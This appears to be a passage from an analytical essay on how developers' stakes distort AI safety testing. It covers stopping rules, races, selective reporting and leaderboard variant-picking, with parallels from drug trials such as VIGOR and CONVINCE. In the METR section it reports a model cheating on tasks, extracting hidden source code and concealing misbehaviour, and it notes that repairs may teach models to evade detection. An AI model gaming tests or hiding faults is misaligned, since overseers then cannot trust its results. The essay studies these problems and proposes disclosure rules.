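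The assumption that the tester has to persuade somebody else fits AI worst, because large developers mostly decide on release themselves. Suppose the developer gains 60 from any release and bears some share of the 480 loss from an unsafe one. If its share is less than an eighth, it gains even from releasing a model it knows is unsafe. No test result could change its decision, so it has no reason to test. If its share is a quarter, it gains 60 from a safe release and loses a net 60 on an unsafe one, and it tests until it reaches a lead or a deficit of three.

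Most developers need the cooperation of customers, a board, safety staff or a government. Brocas and Carrillo's result then applies to the strictest of those who can stop the release. Anyone who is easier to satisfy, or whom management can overrule, doesn't change when testing stops.

Henry and Ottaviani's case for the tester's authority is strongest when research is slow and expensive, as in clinical trials or uplift trials. For cheap automated tests, the better arrangement in their model is for a decision-maker to set a demanding standard in advance.

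### A decision-maker with different suspicions

So far, the tester and the decision-maker have started with the same beliefs. A regulator or a customer may be more suspicious than the developer, and may suspect different things.

Iqbal and Rainforth (2026), in *Designing Experiments for External Decision Makers*, simulated a manufacturer who has to convince a sceptical consumer. The manufacturer inspects a batch of goods, divided into 16 zones, before the consumer accepts or rejects it. Each inspection destroys eight units, and the manufacturer can inspect at most 30 times. The manufacturer starts out 60% sure that the goods are acceptable and doesn't know where any defects might be. The consumer starts at 40%, suspects four particular zones, and accepts only if at least 80% sure.

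The researchers trained one program to inspect as if the manufacturer would make the final decision, and another to anticipate the consumer's rule. They then tested each on 50,000 simulated batches.

| Inspection policy | Average loss to the manufacturer |
|---|---|
| Plans for its own decision, stops when ready | 0.648 |
| Inspects zones at random, all 30 inspections | 0.524 |
| Plans for its own decision, all 30 inspections | 0.414 |
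| Anticipates the consumer, stops when ready | 0.265 |

The manufacturer loses 1 if the consumer makes a wrong decision and 0.004 for each inspection. The program that planned for the manufacturer's own decision stopped before the fifteenth inspection on 73% of the batches. By then the evidence was sufficient for that decision, but the consumer accepted fewer than 1% of the batches. The program that anticipated the consumer's decision stopped that early on only 43%.

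This manufacturer loses from any wrong decision, including the acceptance of bad goods, so it isn't an interested tester of the kind described above. The experiment therefore isn't evidence about bias. It does show that a strict decision-maker can make a tester continue when it would otherwise have stopped, as long as the tester knows the decision-maker's standard and can meet it.

The consumer's suspicions also changed what the manufacturer tested. The program that anticipated the consumer sent 96% of its first five inspections to the four suspected zones, compared with 15% for the other program. The manufacturer had no reason of its own to inspect those zones, but their results did the most to change the consumer's mind. A regulator who announces which dangers worry her can expect a developer to test for those first. If she has overlooked a danger, her announcement may draw testing away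 from it.

### What a race adds

Competition gives a developer another reason to stop testing, because a rival may launch first. In Henry and Ottaviani's model, this would be a higher cost of delay, and it can affect even a developer who cares about safety.

Suppose a developer decides for itself when to stop testing and has the same payoffs as the tester with no stake, except that during each batch there is a 5% chance that a rival launches first and makes the developer's release worth nothing. The developer's best rule is then to release at a lead of five and give up at a deficit of two, instead of seven and three. The share of its released models that are unsafe rises from 0.8% to 3%.

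When an interested tester must persuade an independent decision-maker, the release point stays at three despite the same race, because the decision-maker still won't accept less. The race only makes the tester abandon a disappointing model sooner, at a deficit of three instead of four. A decision-maker who isn't in the race can therefore keep competition from lowering the release point, which a developer's own management can't easily do.

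Much of this cost of delay falls on the developer alone. If a rival launches a comparable model first, customers still get most of the benefit, and the rival gains the sales that the slower developer loses. The public would therefore want the developer to give less weight to launching first, especially if the rival's model is just as safe.

Qi (2026), in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, models a race between two firms. Each develops an AI system that becomes better and safer with time, and the first to release gets more than half of the market. Each firm would like to wait, but if it expects its rival to release on a certain day, it gains by releasing slightly earlier. Qi finds that the firms release earlier than a firm without rivals would, and earlier than is best for society. They release even earlier when the first to release gets a larger share of the market.

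Competition to release first can greatly lower the quality at which a firm releases. Suppose that in Qi's worked example the firms discount the future at a tenth of the rate at which quality improves. A firm with no rival would release at 91% of the maximum quality. With a rival, the formula gives release at 51% of the maximum if the first firm to release gets 60% of the market, and at 32% if it gets 70%.

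These figures deserve little weight. Qi describes the paper as preliminary and incomplete, and it has not been peer reviewed. In its model, both firms release on the same date, although the equation compares releasing first with waiting to release second. Quality also improves on a known schedule, so the firms never receive a test result that could change their plans. The direction of the effect is more credible because simpler models produce the same result. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) reviews research on AI races and describes models in which developers make a single choice and sacrifice safety to finish first.

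Developers could escape the race if each knew that the others would wait too. In January 2026, Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, agreed but said such an agreement would be very hard to enforce. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) starts from these remarks and models two firms that keep developing a technology. The further they go, the greater the risk of a disaster that ends all profits for both.

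If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, both eventually stop, but only after the technology has advanced at least as far as a firm without a rival would have taken it. If each firm learns too slowly that the other has stopped, both may continue until a disaster occurs, because a firm that stops gives up profits long before its rival responds.

Fudenberg and Koh's firms decide when to stop developing rather than testing, but a developer considering another month of tests has a similar problem. It loses less by waiting if its rivals will wait too, and they can only match the delay if they can see it. More openness doesn't always help, though. When each firm is only moderately confident that the other is rational, speeding up news of whether the other has stopped can at first make matters worse, because each firm then prefers to wait for proof that the other has stopped. Stopping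 first becomes worthwhile again only when the news is fast enough.

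## When tests can be repeated, hidden or redefined

So far the decision-maker has seen every result, but a developer that tests in private can choose which ones to report. This selective reporting can mislead the decision-maker even when every number in the report is true.

Take the earlier test that requires 299 runs without a failure. A model that fails 1% of the time has a 4.95% chance of passing it. Now suppose the tester may run 20 such campaigns and show only the best one. The chance that at least one of them is clean is

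1 − (1 − 0.0495)^20 = 64%

The 20 campaigns together contain 5,980 runs and about 60 failures, which suggests a failure rate near 1%. But the decision-maker sees only one campaign, with 299 genuine runs and no failures.

She gives the clean record too much weight. A much safer model, with a failure rate of 0.1%, passes a single campaign 74% of the time. If the developer ran only one campaign, a pass has a likelihood ratio of 0.74/0.05, or about 15. If the pass is the best result from 20 campaigns, the safer model was almost certain to produce one, and the ratio is 1/0.64, or about 1.6.

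This problem is worse than optional stopping because the decision-maker doesn't see the failures. Mammona, the drug tester in Gandenberger's story, chose when to stop but reported every patient, so the regulator could still work out the right odds. Here, the decision-maker could correct for the repeated tests only if she knew that the tester could run 20 campaigns. She could then demand 594 clean runs in a single campaign instead of 299, which would bring the chance of a false pass back to 5%.

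### What silence reveals

Suppose the decision-maker in the running example knows that the developer ran one more batch of tests but didn't report the result. A good result would have helped the developer, who would have reported it, so she can infer that the result was bad and halve her estimate of the odds of safety.

Economists call the general version of this argument unravelling. Lou (2023), in *Private Experimentation, Data Truncation, and Verifiable Disclosure*, traces it to papers from around 1980 by Sanford Grossman, Oliver Hart and Paul Milgrom. A developer with the best possible result will show it. The developers who stay silent then look worse on average, so the one with the next-best result gains by showing it too, and so on down to the worst. The argument requires that everyone knows the developer has results, that showing them costs nothing, and that the developer can prove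 they are genuine.

The first requirement is the most likely to fail in AI testing. If the decision-maker thinks there is only a 50% chance that the developer ran the extra batch, silence may mean that there was nothing to report. The developer then stays silent with probability 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/3 = 2/3 if the model is safe, and 1/2 + 1/2 × 2/3 = 5/6 if it is unsafe. The likelihood ratio of silence is 0.8, so the odds that the model is safe fall by a fifth instead of a half. If she thinks the chance of an extra batch is 10%, they fall by only 3%. A developer that ran no extra batch loses the same small amount of trust as one that hid a bad result.

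Lou's own model gives a more optimistic result for secret testing. The tester can run as many tests of any design as he likes and can prove each result he shows, but he can't prove that he has shown everything. Lou finds that he still reveals essentially all the evidence. In the paper, which is marked preliminary and incomplete, Lou explains why using the example of a professor who wants a raise from a dean.

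The professor's research is good with probability 20%. The dean will give him a small raise if she is 40% sure that it is good, and a slightly larger one if she is 80% sure. If she could see every test, he would choose one that lifts her belief to exactly 40% when he passes, and he would get the small raise half the time. If he can test in private, this plan fails, because after passing the first test he could secretly take a second, conclusive one and show the result only if he passes. The dean knows this, so she no longer trusts the first result alone. He then does better to start with a stricter test that lifts her belief to 80%, but he is still worse off than if she could see every test. (Lou gives his chance of passing the stricter test as 40%, but the probabilities in the example imply 25%.)

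Lou's result requires that the tester want the same decision whatever the truth is, and that anyone showing a test result also show all the earlier ones, so that only the latest results can be hidden. The second condition prevents a tester from running 20 campaigns and showing only a clean one, because a tester whose seventeenth campaign was clean would have to show the sixteen before it. The result is therefore a good argument for numbered test records, but it offers no reassurance where a developer can choose which campaign to show.

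### When hidden testing helps both sides

*Hidden Testing and Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Herresthal, 2022) models a company and a regulator who both want to keep a safe product on the market and withdraw an unsafe one. The regulator needs a higher probability of safety than the company does before she will keep the product. The company can run free tests until a deadline. The regulator sees the results and how long the company tested if testing is public, but if it is hidden she sees neither unless the company shows her its whole record.

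With the payoffs from the running example, hiding results can help the regulator. Suppose a model is on the market with odds of safety of 16 to 1, and the regulator will keep it there as long as the odds are at least 8 to 1. The developer can test for up to two months. In each month, the tests have a 3/4 chance of proving a safe model safe and a 1/2 chance of proving an unsafe model unsafe. A month with no proof either way therefore halves the odds. The developer gains 60 if a safe model stays on the market and loses 60 if an unsafe one does, so it would keep the model at any odds above 1 to 1.

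If testing is public, the developer stops after one inconclusive month. The odds are then 8 to 1, and the regulator leaves the model on the market. A second inconclusive month would lower the odds to 4 to 1, and she would withdraw the model while the developer still wants to sell it. Because testing stops after one month, an unsafe model has only a 1/2 chance of being discovered.

If testing is hidden, an inconclusive month can't hurt the developer, so it tests for both months and reports only proof of danger. An unsafe model now has a 3/4 chance of being discovered. If the developer reports nothing, the regulator's odds that the model is safe rise to 64 to 1, because a safe model always leads to silence and an unsafe one does so only a quarter of the time.

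The outcome changes with how much the developer would lose from an unsafe model.

| Developer's payoff if an unsafe model stays on the market | Value to regulator, public testing | Value to regulator, hidden testing |
|---|---|---|
| Gains 60, as with a safe one | 28.2 | 28.2 |
| Loses 60 | 42.4 | 49.4 |
| Loses 180 | 52.9 | 49.4 |

The developer in the first row never tests, because the regulator would keep the model even without tests. The developer in the last row is worried enough to test for both months even when its tests are public, so secrecy only lets it hide an inconclusive record that would have made the regulator withdraw the model.

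Herresthal proves that both sides gain from hidden testing when the regulator initially favours keeping the product and the company's own standard is below a critical level (2 to 1 in the example). But the company must still want to withdraw a product it knows is dangerous. If it wants the product sold whether or not it is dangerous, hidden and public testing give the same result.

The regulator can do better still by inspecting some records at random. In the middle row, she could inspect a third of them, the largest share that still keeps the developer testing for the second month. This would raise her value from 49.4 to 50.6. The further apart the regulator and developer are, the fewer records she should inspect.

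This argument for secrecy applies to rather few AI tests. Secrecy helps only when the regulator can't order both months of testing and see all the results. If she could, she would get 52.9 whatever the developer's stake. Herresthal's main model also assumes that an inconclusive test lowers confidence in safety, but testers who search for a dangerous flaw and find nothing usually become more confident that the AI model is safe. Herresthal notes that in this case the company would keep testing in public anyway, and that hiding the results could never help the regulator. In an extension of Herresthal's model, though, both sides can gain from secrecy when evidence arrives gradually and can point either way, as it does in the running example.

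Lou and Herresthal disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because the tester cares about the truth in only one of the two papers. Both papers assume that the decision-maker knows exactly which tests the tester could have run. Developers have three common ways to improve a result that work best when the decision-maker doesn't know this.

### Choosing among model variants

Chatbot Arena is a website that ranks AI models using scores based on visitors' votes. Visitors ask a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) found that companies could enter several unreleased variants of a model, see the scores in private, and publish only the score of the variant they released. Over three months shortly before releasing its Llama 4 models, Meta tested 27 variants, or 43 including those on a separate leaderboard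 for images. Google tested ten in the same period, and academic laboratories tested none.

Arena, which runs the site, first replied that it publishes only the score of the model a company releases. Simon Willison, who blogs about AI, objected that a company can still use the scores to choose which model to release.

The best of 27 scores can be high because that variant is better or because it was lucky. *Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena's technical note on the dispute, argues that only luck is a problem, since a benchmark ought to help companies find their best model. To measure luck, Singh and colleagues, many of whom worked for the AI company Cohere, entered the same Cohere model twice under different names. It scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between the two entries. Arena replied that the two scores' margins of error, roughly 20 points either way, overlap.

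Both are right. The gap is no evidence that the two entries differ, so a company that publishes the higher score gains from chance. With margins that wide, the best of 27 identical entries would score about 20 points too high on average. In Arena's simulation, the gain was about 11 points for 50 entries with 3,000 votes each. Singh and colleagues' simulation produced gains of 50 to 100 points, but it deserves less weight because they had to assume how much the variants differ.

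New votes remove the luck because they are independent of the votes used to make the choice. Arena's policy as of April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, is that a model a company tested anonymously has only a preliminary score until enough people have voted on it after release. Companies may still test several variants and withdraw an unreleased one at any time. But once Arena starts testing a public model, it will not pause or end the test, and it publishes the score.

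Collecting new votes doesn't help if the scores come from different models. According to The Decoder, Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. Arena now requires written confirmation that a model it lists before release is identical to the one the company will release.

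The same arithmetic applies when the test measures safety rather than popularity. If a developer puts 20 candidate models through the 299-run test and each of them fails 1% of the time, there is again a 64% chance that at least one passes. The developer can reasonably choose that candidate, but should then test it again with 299 new runs and report the second result. A model that fails 1% of the time has only a 5% chance of passing this second test.

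### Repairing a model and running the same test again

A developer ought to repair a model that fails a safety test, but the repair can make the old test useless. Suppose a model fails on 1% of all prompts. It fails ten prompts in a 1,000-prompt test, and the developer trains it to handle those ten correctly without changing anything else. The same 1,000 prompts now produce no failures, which appears to rule out a failure rate above 0.3%. The true rate is still almost 1%, and the model would fail about ten of 1,000 new prompts. Passing the repeated test is no evidence of safety, because the repair guaranteed a pass whether or not the model had improved on other prompts.

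Most repairs do some good beyond the failures that prompted them, but rerunning the same test can't measure how much. Singh and colleagues, for example, increased the share of Chatbot Arena conversations in a model's training data from zero to 70%. Its win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 similar questions, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but its gains on other tasks were limited. Arena objected that ArenaHard uses an AI judge and so doesn't represent its own site, where people vote. That is a fair defence of the site, but many safety tests also use fixed questions and an automatic grader, so their scores could be inflated in the same way.

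Developers routinely make repairs shortly before release. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI as saying that, after tests showed the two models resisted jailbreaks less well than before, it adjusted when they refuse high-risk requests. Better scores after such a change are much stronger evidence of improvement if the testers try new attacks.

Using new questions in each round isn't enough if the developer can repair and retest indefinitely, because 20 rounds with cosmetic repairs are no different from 20 test campaigns with no repairs. The decision-maker therefore also needs to know about the failed rounds.

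Repairs can also teach a model to hide its faults. In its June report on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) found that the model cheated and concealed misbehaviour fairly openly. METR took some comfort from this, since it suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies. But METR could become more worried if later models showed far fewer such faults, because they might have learned to evade detection. METR considers this impossible to check with ordinary pre-release tests, because checking requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

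### Deciding afterwards what counts as a failure

A tester who can't repeat a test may still be able to reinterpret the results. In the 299-run test, a model that fails 1% of the time has three failures on average. The tester might decide that one came from a badly worded prompt, or that another did no real harm. If the tester can explain away one failure, the model's chance of passing rises from 5% to 20%. It rises to 42% if the tester can explain away two, and to 65% with three, which is about the same as running 20 campaigns. Each excuse may be reasonable, but the tester looks for excuses only when the model has failed, and doesn't check the clean runs for failures that the grader missed.

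METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much can depend on one such decision. METR was measuring the model's time horizon, which is the number of hours a skilled human needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. But the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR published the result under three different rules.

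| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | not given |

A developer that wanted the model to look harmless would choose the first rule, and one that wanted to advertise its abilities would choose the last. The first is defensible because a model that cheats hasn't done the task, and the last because breaking into hidden files is itself a skill that matters for hacking. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a capable model, so that rule may be less neutral than it looks.

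METR had a standard rule from earlier evaluations, so it didn't have to invent one after seeing the results. It still published all three figures and said that none was a robust measurement. It concluded that the model did not reach OpenAI's critical threshold for AI self-improvement, but based this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, rather than on these figures. If METR had published only the 11.3-hour figure, its conclusion would have looked much better supported than it was.

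Less dramatic choices, such as how to score a test, matter too. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated METR's figures to account for human testers who had tried a task and failed. This raised the models' time horizons by 28% to 47%. But the estimated speed of progress changed by less than 10% in every variation, so a claim about the trend is much less sensitive to scoring choices than a claim that one model is below a limit.

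Scoring will probably involve more judgement as the tasks get harder. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report for METR that models' AI R&D capabilities are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR has added longer and more open-ended tasks. In one, models design new evaluations and METR's staff judge whether the evaluations are useful. No program can check such answers, so the graders need to agree on a standard before they see them.

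### What a report has to disclose

A reader can correct for all of these practices, but only with information that a list of final scores leaves out.

| Practice | What the report has to disclose | What the reader can then do |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating a test | Every campaign the tester started, including abandoned ones, with its results | Pool all the runs, or demand a longer clean record |
| Choosing among variants | The number of variants tested, how the developer chose one, and which results came after the choice | Rely only on new results from the released variant |
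| Repairing and retesting | Each failed round, what the developer changed, and whether later rounds used new questions | Ignore passes on questions that guided the repair |
| Redefining failure | The scoring rule and when the tester wrote it, every result the tester reclassified, and the outcome under other reasonable rules | Check whether the decision depends on the rule |

Singh and colleagues go further, asking Arena to publish every private score permanently and to limit how many variants a company can test at once, for example to three. Herresthal's model suggests that a company that must publish every result may run fewer tests. But Herresthal's main result still holds if the regulator can see when the company stopped testing. The risk of discouraging tests is therefore a reason for caution about requiring every result, but it does little to justify concealing how much testing took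 place.

The decision-maker also needs a way to check that the list is complete. Arena runs the tests on its own site, so it could publish the number of variants without relying on the companies. When a developer tests its own model, nobody outside the company has such a list unless the developer registers its tests in advance or lets an inspector read its logs.

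## What drug trials show about sponsors who control the stopping point

Drug companies pay for many of the trials of their own products and often help decide when those trials end. They also leave better records than AI developers do, because trials have written protocols, regulators hold much of the data, and courts have sometimes forced companies to hand over internal memos. Researchers have used these records for decades to study how trials end.

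Stopping a drug trial early tends to make the drug's benefit look too large and leaves less time for harm to appear.

### Trials that stop because the drug seems to work

Ending a trial early can be justified if the drug works, because every further month denies it to patients in the comparison group and delays it for everyone else. *Initiation and continuation of randomized trials after the publication of a trial*, the plan for a study of what happens after trials that end early, gives this as the main rationale and says the decision should preferably involve an independent committee.

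The sponsor also gains when a trial stops early. In HealthDay's *Too Many Drug Trials Stopped Early*, the clinical researcher Gordon Guyatt said that everyone stood to benefit except, perhaps, the public. He said that a big early result makes a drug easier to market. Stopping early can also save the company millions, and the journal that publishes the result gets publicity.

In 2008, Trotta and other Italian researchers analysed 25 cancer trials, published over 11 years, that had stopped early because the drug seemed to help. According to ecancer, a cancer news site, 14 of the 25 appeared between 2005 and 2007, and companies used 11 of those 14 (79%) to support applications to sell the drug. The researchers took this as a sign that commercial interests play a part in stopping trials.

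This evidence is weak because it covers only fourteen trials and the 79% isn't compared with a figure for completed trials. If companies also submit 79% of their completed cancer trials to regulators, we can learn nothing about early stopping from the figure. BioSpace's *Are Drugs Trials Stopped Early To Exaggerate Benefits?* reports a more innocent explanation for the growing number of early stops, which is that better-designed trials detect benefits sooner.

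*Early Termination of Oncology Clinical Trials in the United States* found that 22.7% of the trials it covered, from 2007 to 2015, ended early. Only a minority of these stopped because the drug was clearly working, clearly failing or too toxic. Poor recruitment accounted for about a third of the early endings.

### How much an early stop overstates the benefit

A 2005 review by Victor Montori and colleagues covered 143 trials that had stopped early because the treatment appeared beneficial. According to the summary in *The orthopaedic trauma literature*, the trials had recruited 63% of their planned patients on average, and the median trial had recorded only 66 outcome events, such as deaths or heart attacks. The median reduction in risk was 47%, which is very large for a new treatment, and trials with fewer events reported bigger effects.

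In a trial with two equal groups and exactly these median results, about 43 of the 66 events would occur in the group without the drug and 23 in the group with it. The 95% confidence interval for the reduction in risk would run from about 11% to 68%, so the drug could be highly effective or barely worth taking.

To measure the exaggeration, researchers need to compare early-stopped trials with completed trials of the same treatment. *Stopping randomized trials early for benefit* (Briel, Lane and colleagues, 2009) set out the protocol for such a study. Bassler and colleagues reported the results in 2010, comparing 91 early-stopped trials with 424 completed ones on the same 63 questions. The relative risk (the risk with the treatment divided by the risk without it) was on average 0.71 times as high in the early-stopped trials as in the completed ones. So if completed trials showed that a drug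 reduced risk by 20%, early-stopped trials would typically show a reduction of about 43%.

The statistical objection to this comparison is that a trial's results determine which group it belongs to. Suppose many research teams run identical trials of a drug that reduces deaths by 20%. Halfway through, their estimates vary by chance around 20%, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. A team stops at that point if its estimate is at least 28%, which is close to O'Brien and Fleming's boundary for a trial with two looks.

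| Trials | Share of all trials | Average estimated reduction in deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped halfway | 21% | 34% |
| Completed | 79% | 18% |
| All, weighted by number of patients | 100% | 20% |

The early-stopped trials overstate the benefit, and the completed ones understate it because the trials with the luckiest results stopped early. Pooling all the trials gives the right answer, but comparing the two groups makes early stopping look worse than it is. The relative risk is 0.66 in the early-stopped trials and 0.82 in the completed ones, a ratio of 0.81, even though every team tested the same drug and followed its rule honestly. This sorting must explain some of the gap that Bassler and colleagues reported.

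A regulator often can't pool trials, because she has only the one that stopped early. In the example, she would see an average benefit of 34% when the true benefit is 20%. Later trials might correct the figure, but doctors may be reluctant to withhold a drug from a comparison group after a trial with a positive result.

Steven Goodman, a biostatistician at Johns Hopkins, doubted that the exaggeration always matters. In I.M. Matters' *When trials are cut short, who benefits?* (2009), he argued that if a treatment saves lives, a doctor may give it whether it cuts deaths by 10% or 20%. He added that the original plan may have been too long, and that readers can tell from a wide margin of error not to rely on the estimate. His argument is convincing for a drug with few side effects. But if a drug's side effects are worth bearing for a 34% reduction in deaths and not for 20%, the exaggeration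 changes the decision.

An early-stopped trial is also worst at measuring those side effects. *The standards of reporting trials in pets (PetSORT)*, a guideline for veterinary research, warns that a trial stopped early for benefit may be too small to detect even a fairly common harm. Stopping early thus gives a sponsor with a stake in release both a larger measured benefit and a shorter list of harms.

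### CONVINCE, which ended for commercial reasons

A sponsor can also end a trial before its results are known. The CONVINCE trial enrolled 16,602 patients at 661 centres in 15 countries to compare a slow-release form of verapamil, a blood pressure drug, with two older, cheaper drugs. Pharmacia, which made the verapamil, closed the trial in 2000, two years early. By then the company had spent about $50 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Medical Journal Assails Company for Halting Drug Trial* (2003).

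Henry Black, who led the study, said the company had told him only that it was stopping for "commercial reasons". He told HealthDay in *A Promising Blood Pressure Trial Cut Short* that, as far as the researchers knew, the decision had a lot to do with a merger.

The trial was designed to show that verapamil prevented strokes, heart attacks and deaths from cardiovascular disease as well as the older drugs did. *Principal Results of the Controlled Onset Verapamil Investigation of Cardiovascular End Points* (Black, Elliott and colleagues) reports 364 such events with verapamil and 365 with the other drugs. The hazard ratio, which compares event rates in the two groups, was 1.02, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.88 to 1.18. Although the event counts were almost identical, the interval allows for up to 18% more events with verapamil, and the trial failed to demonstrate equivalence.

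More time would have made the result more precise. The trial recorded fewer than a third of its planned events, as Wellbery notes in *COER Verapamil Is Ineffective in Preventing CV Disease*. With three times as many events and the same hazard ratio, the confidence interval would have narrowed to about 0.94 to 1.11. But according to the American College of Cardiology's *Controlled ONset Verapamil INvestigation of Cardiovascular Endpoints Trial* (2010), about 40% of patients in each group had already stopped taking their assigned drug. That makes any two drugs look more alike, and finishing the trial wouldn't have fixed it.

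Black said that only an independent monitoring board had seen any results when the trial ended, and that neither the researchers nor the company had. This rules out optional stopping, because the company couldn't have based its decision to stop on the results. The estimate is therefore imprecise but not biased towards verapamil.

Pharmacia's commercial stake still affected how much evidence everyone else got. The company was already selling the drug and would have paid for the remaining years of the trial, while doctors and patients would have received much of the benefit from a clear answer. Henry and Ottaviani's model of drug approval predicts that a company in this position will stop research too soon. That prediction doesn't depend on the company fearing the result, and there is no evidence that Pharmacia did.

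Bruce Psaty and Drummond Rennie criticized the decision in an editorial in *JAMA*, which published the incomplete results. They argued that the company had broken its agreement with the volunteers, who had joined to contribute to medical knowledge. The volunteers also lost their free drugs and care. Catherine DeAngelis, the journal's editor, told the *Los Angeles Times* that she could understand the decision economically but thought it was ethically wrong.

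### VIGOR and its two cut-off dates

A sponsor can benefit from the date on which researchers stop counting events, even if the trial runs its course. The VIGOR trial compared rofecoxib, a painkiller that Merck sold as Vioxx, with an older painkiller, naproxen, in 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis. The trial was mainly about stomach damage, and rofecoxib caused less of it. But the researchers counted stomach events for a month longer than they counted heart attacks, and they didn't mention the difference in the article they published in November 2000.

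In that extra month, three more patients on rofecoxib had heart attacks, and none on naproxen did. In *Expression of Concern*, Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen (2005) recalculated the results with these heart attacks included. They were editors of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which had published the trial.

| Patients | Heart attacks counted | Rofecoxib | Naproxen | Relative risk | 95% confidence interval |
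|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | Up to the earlier date | 17 | 4 | 4.25 | 1.39 to 17.37 |
| All | Including the later three | 20 | 4 | 5.00 | 1.68 to 20.13 |
| With no medical need for aspirin | Up to the earlier date | 9 | 4 | 2.25 | 0.63 to 10.02 |
| With no medical need for aspirin | Including the later three | 12 | 4 | 3.00 | 0.91 to 12.78 |

The later date would have revealed no new danger. At the rates the trial had already recorded, the extra month would be expected to add about 2.8 heart attacks with rofecoxib and 0.7 with naproxen, close to the actual three with rofecoxib and none with naproxen. Merck argued in its defence that the three events did not materially change the article's conclusions, the trade magazine MM&M reported, and this is fair with respect to the overall risk.

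The article concluded that patients with no medical need for aspirin, such as those without a history of heart disease, had a different risk of heart attack from patients who did need it. That would reassure a doctor treating people with healthy hearts. All three heart attacks missing from the article happened to patients in this supposedly safer group, and Curfman and colleagues called the conclusion misleading.

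But the conclusion was weak even without the missing events. Nine heart attacks against four is compatible with a tenfold increase in risk. The article also presented the overall gap as a benefit of naproxen rather than a danger of rofecoxib. Naproxen would have to prevent 76% of heart attacks to explain a relative risk of 4.25, but later observational studies put the figure at about 14%.

The authors and the editors disagreed mostly about the cut-off date. Claire Bombardier, the lead author, told HealthDay that the article had followed its pre-specified plan (*Vioxx Drama Echoes Earlier Concerns About Missing Data*). She and ten other authors who didn't work for Merck later defended the article in the journal. Another author, Thomas Schnitzer, told Pharm Exec that the trial's independent safety board had decided during the study to look at heart problems and had set the date itself. If so,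 the date was set after the trial began and before the analysis.

The editors had obtained a memo, subpoenaed by lawyers suing Merck, showing that at least two authors knew of the three heart attacks four and a half months before publication. The editors also found that someone had deleted other data on heart problems from the manuscript two days before the authors first submitted it.

A cut-off date set in advance is a good defence against the charge of choosing a date to suit the results, but it doesn't justify leaving out later events the authors already know about. They could have kept the planned analysis and reported the three heart attacks alongside it.

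Publishing the later data might not have changed much. Merck's supporters point out, in a reply to *What have we learnt from Vioxx?*, that the company presented those data at a public meeting of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in February 2001. Merck still sold rofecoxib until September 2004. By then more than 80 million people had taken it and annual sales had passed $2.5 billion, according to *Failing the Public Health* (2004). *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* reports that another trial had found 16 extra heart attacks or strokes per 1,000 patients with no history of heart disease.

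The cut-off date can matter much more than it did in VIGOR. In a trial of celecoxib, a similar painkiller, the early cut-off produced the finding. The trial reported fewer stomach ulcers after six months, but *Reporting bias in medical research* notes that the trial's researchers already had results for the full 12 months, which showed no advantage, and didn't disclose them.

Researchers can also stop counting harms at a different time for each patient. Psaty and Kronmal (2008) examined a Merck trial of rofecoxib for people with cognitive impairment, using documents that Kronmal had first reviewed for a lawyer suing the company. The trial had no safety board to raise objections. Merck's July 2001 report to the FDA used an "on-treatment" analysis, which generally leaves out deaths that occur well after a patient stops taking the drug. This method can hide a real danger, because a patient who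 feels ill may give up the drug and die later. Even so, Psaty and Kronmal report that the analysis showed 29 deaths among 1,067 patients on rofecoxib and 17 among 1,075 on a placebo.

### Deadlines also affect public reviewers

The FDA's reviewers gain nothing from a drug's sales, but they have deadlines. Since the 1990s, companies have paid the agency fees, and it has aimed to decide on each drug within a set time, usually six months for the most important drugs and ten for most others.

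In March 2008, Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported that drugs approved shortly before a deadline later had more safety problems. The FDA said it couldn't reproduce their numbers. Douglas Throckmorton, an FDA deputy director, objected that the agency approves the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*.

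Carpenter then released corrected data and a 151-page memo. He admitted omitting four or five "black box" warnings, the most serious kind a drug label can carry, but said the FDA had also missed many. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives both sets of figures for drugs that later received a black box warning or left the market.

| Version | Approved near a deadline | Other drugs |
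|---|---|---|
| Original | 14% | 3% |
| Corrected | 15% of 88 | 5% of 226 |

The corrected percentages amount to about 13 problem drugs near a deadline and 11 others. A gap this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. But with about 24 problem drugs, four or five missing warnings is a substantial error, and the two sides clearly classified the approvals differently. The 88 drugs are 28% of the total, far short of the vast majority Throckmorton described.

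A bigger difficulty is that drugs with mixed evidence may take longer to review. They would then cluster near the deadline and cause more problems later, even if the deadline did no harm.

Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2011), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, extended the study to a longer period and more kinds of safety problem, and used matching to compare similar drugs. They again found that approvals bunched before deadlines and that the drugs approved then had worse safety records. They suggested that reviewers under pressure cut short the final discussions about warnings and labels. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, in *Time Enough for Safety*, replied that the new analysis also contained clear errors and left out obvious alternative explanations.

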